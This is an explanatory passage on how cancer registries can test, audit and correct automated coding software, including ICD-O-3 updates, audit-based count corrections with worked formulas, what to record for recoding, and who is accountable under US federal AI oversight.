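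The 2027 update again adds no codes, but it adds many terms for skin and endocrine tumours and changes a few behaviour digits. A change from /1 to /3 can make a tumour reportable, so its count can jump in January even if the disease has not become more common. According to NAACCR, the behaviour changes and some of the terms apply only to cancers diagnosed in 2027 or later. For months, registries will receive reports on both 2026 and 2027 diagnoses, and the software can code them correctly only if it has the diagnosis date. In the edit checks for endocrine tumours, the new pairings of site and cell type will be valid from 2027, and the rest of the revision will follow in 2028.

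Registries have several months to prepare for new ICD-O-3 terms. NAACCR's *ICD-O-3 Implementation Guidelines* dates the 2026 documents to April 2025 and the 2027 documents to 15 July 2026. Before the new year, staff can test the software on past reports that contain the new terms. From 1 January, a person should code any report containing a term that the software failed on.

A registry needs to handle a new model version or laboratory template in the same way, by finding out the date of the change, testing the software on affected reports beforehand, and having people code those reports until the software passes. ONS repeated its double coding when it changed software again in January 2022. These checks are still needed when a new version codes more records automatically. The version that ONS adopted in 2020 coded 80.4% of deaths automatically in a test on 3,844 records, up from 76.7%, but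 it also reduced the number of deaths coded to infections by a fifth.

Template changes are harder to foresee, because laboratories may not announce them. SEER's coding software reads every text field in a report, including the clinical history, which people following coding manuals are supposed to leave out. If a laboratory starts listing patients' earlier cancers in that field, the software could code the old cancer instead of the new one. The registry can ask laboratories to announce changes and send a few sample messages, and can rely on the frequency test for laboratories that don't.

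### Correcting a count from an audit

An audit can also correct a published count. Suppose the software has coded 10,000 reports and given 500 of them the code for a particular cancer. Registrars audit a random 1,000 of the 10,000. They find six that have the code but shouldn't and two that should have it but don't. The software has therefore added a net four cases per 1,000 reports, or 40 in all, so the corrected count is about 460:

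corrected count = software's count − (all reports / audited reports) × (wrong inclusions − omissions)

500 − 10 × (6 − 2) = 460

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general form of this method and noted that survey statisticians already knew the version described here as the difference estimator. The method works because a random audit contains, on average, the same proportion of each kind of error as the whole set. Subtracting the average error found in the audit therefore removes the software's bias, even if nobody knows what causes the errors.

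The uncertainty comes mostly from how few errors the auditors find:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × (all reports / audited reports) × √(wrong inclusions + omissions)

1.96 × 10 × √8 ≈ 55

The true count is therefore probably between 405 and 515. That range includes 500, so the audit hasn't shown that the software overcounts. If both kinds of error were equally common, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. The registry would do better to audit more reports than to publish 460 as a firm correction.

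The software's codes still make the estimate much more precise. If the registry ignored them and used only the audit, it would find 46 true cases in 1,000 reports and again estimate 460, but with a margin of about 130. To reduce the margin to 55 without the software, registrars would have to audit more than five times as many reports.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reach the same answer by a different method in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. They wanted to count breast cancer recurrences in the Georgia Cancer Registry, where hospitals' recurrence reports contain errors, so they had staff review the records of 200 randomly chosen patients. Their formula multiplies the number of flagged cases by the share of flagged cases that are right, then adds the missed cases found in the review, scaled up to the full set of records. For example, a model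 might give a code to 500 of 10,000 reports, and staff might audit a random 1,000. If 44 of the 50 audited reports with the code are right, and the audit finds 2 others that should have had it, the estimated count is 0.88 × 500 + 2 × 10, or 460.

Registrars can also narrow the range with less work by treating the two kinds of error separately. If they check all 500 reports with the code, which takes about nine more hours, they know the number of wrong inclusions exactly. Only the omissions remain uncertain, and the margin falls from 55 to about 28. Halving the margin by enlarging the random audit instead would take four times as many reports. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such audits, and warns that treating the software's codes as correct leads people to plan samples that are too small.

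The correction depends on three conditions:

- **The audit is random.** Reports that registrars happened to query, or a sample that leaves out high-confidence codes, can't correct the whole count.
- **The developers didn't train the software on the audited reports.** It will do unusually well on reports it has already seen. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping and show on housing data that it makes the margin too narrow.
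- **The auditors are right.** If they share the software's mistakes, the correction misses those mistakes.

Correcting the total also does not correct the individual records. About 60 of the 500 cases are probably false, but the sample identifies only six of them, so the registry has to recode the cases before anyone uses the records to study individual patients.

### What to record, and how to recode

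If a laboratory's template changed in March and staff notice in June, the registry has to find every report that the software misread in between. It can do that only if it stored the following for each code:

- the laboratory's message as it arrived, and the text that the software extracted from it
- the laboratory and the date
- the version of the model, with any prompt, and the version of the coding rules
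- the code, its score, the next most likely codes and the threshold in force
- whether a person reviewed the code, who it was, and what they changed
- the tumour record that the report fed into

If, to save space, a registry deletes the reports that screening rejected, and the model turns out to have missed a rare cancer, nobody can screen those reports again. The developers of SEER's shared software have written a program that keeps only the most complete version of a pathology report and deletes or hides the earlier ones. No registry was using it when SEER updated its manual in December 2025. A registry that adopts it should keep the version its coding software used.

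Once staff have found the affected reports, they correct the fault, code the reports again and check a sample by hand. They should keep the old codes, marked as replaced, so that researchers who used the earlier data can trace the difference. They also have to consolidate those patients' records again. SEER can include the corrected counts when it next revises its figures for earlier years.

Anyone who analyses the data needs to know about the switch to software. ONS set a good example by publishing the ratio for each cause with its margin of error, explaining the largest changes, and releasing the anonymised sample with both sets of codes so that others could make their own comparisons. A cancer registry could publish the same by cancer site, along with the date of the switch, the share of codes that nobody reviewed, and any faults found since. If the research data also showed which codes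 a person had confirmed, analysts could test whether their results depend on the unreviewed ones.

### Who is accountable

US federal oversight of SEER's system is light. The Department of Health and Human Services lists the project behind SEER's coder in the inventory of AI systems it must publish (HHS, 2024), and classes it as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting. Federal policy reserved its strictest testing and monitoring requirements for systems in those two classes.

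The classification is defensible, since no doctor treats a patient based on a registry code, and the department classifies HHS's *MedCoder*, which codes causes of death, the same way. But registry statistics guide decisions about screening, hospital services and suspected cancer clusters, and an error in them can affect many people without anyone noticing.

The rest of the entry lists no formal authority to operate and describes the privacy assessment as ongoing, although the system uses identifiable patient data. Only limited documentation was available for review within the agency, according to the entry. It gives no implementation date, although registries had used the coder in live work since 2021. For 2025, HHS used a "high-impact" category instead and put only two of its systems in it, according to FedScoop. HealthLeaders reported in February 2026 that the department's data left unclear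 how it monitors its AI tools for harm.

Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the registry, which owns the data and submits the figures under its name. Its director should sign the decision to launch and appoint someone to run the audit who doesn't run the software and who has the power to stop automatic coding the same day. The supplier's contract should require notice of every new version early enough for the registry to run it alongside the old one before switching.
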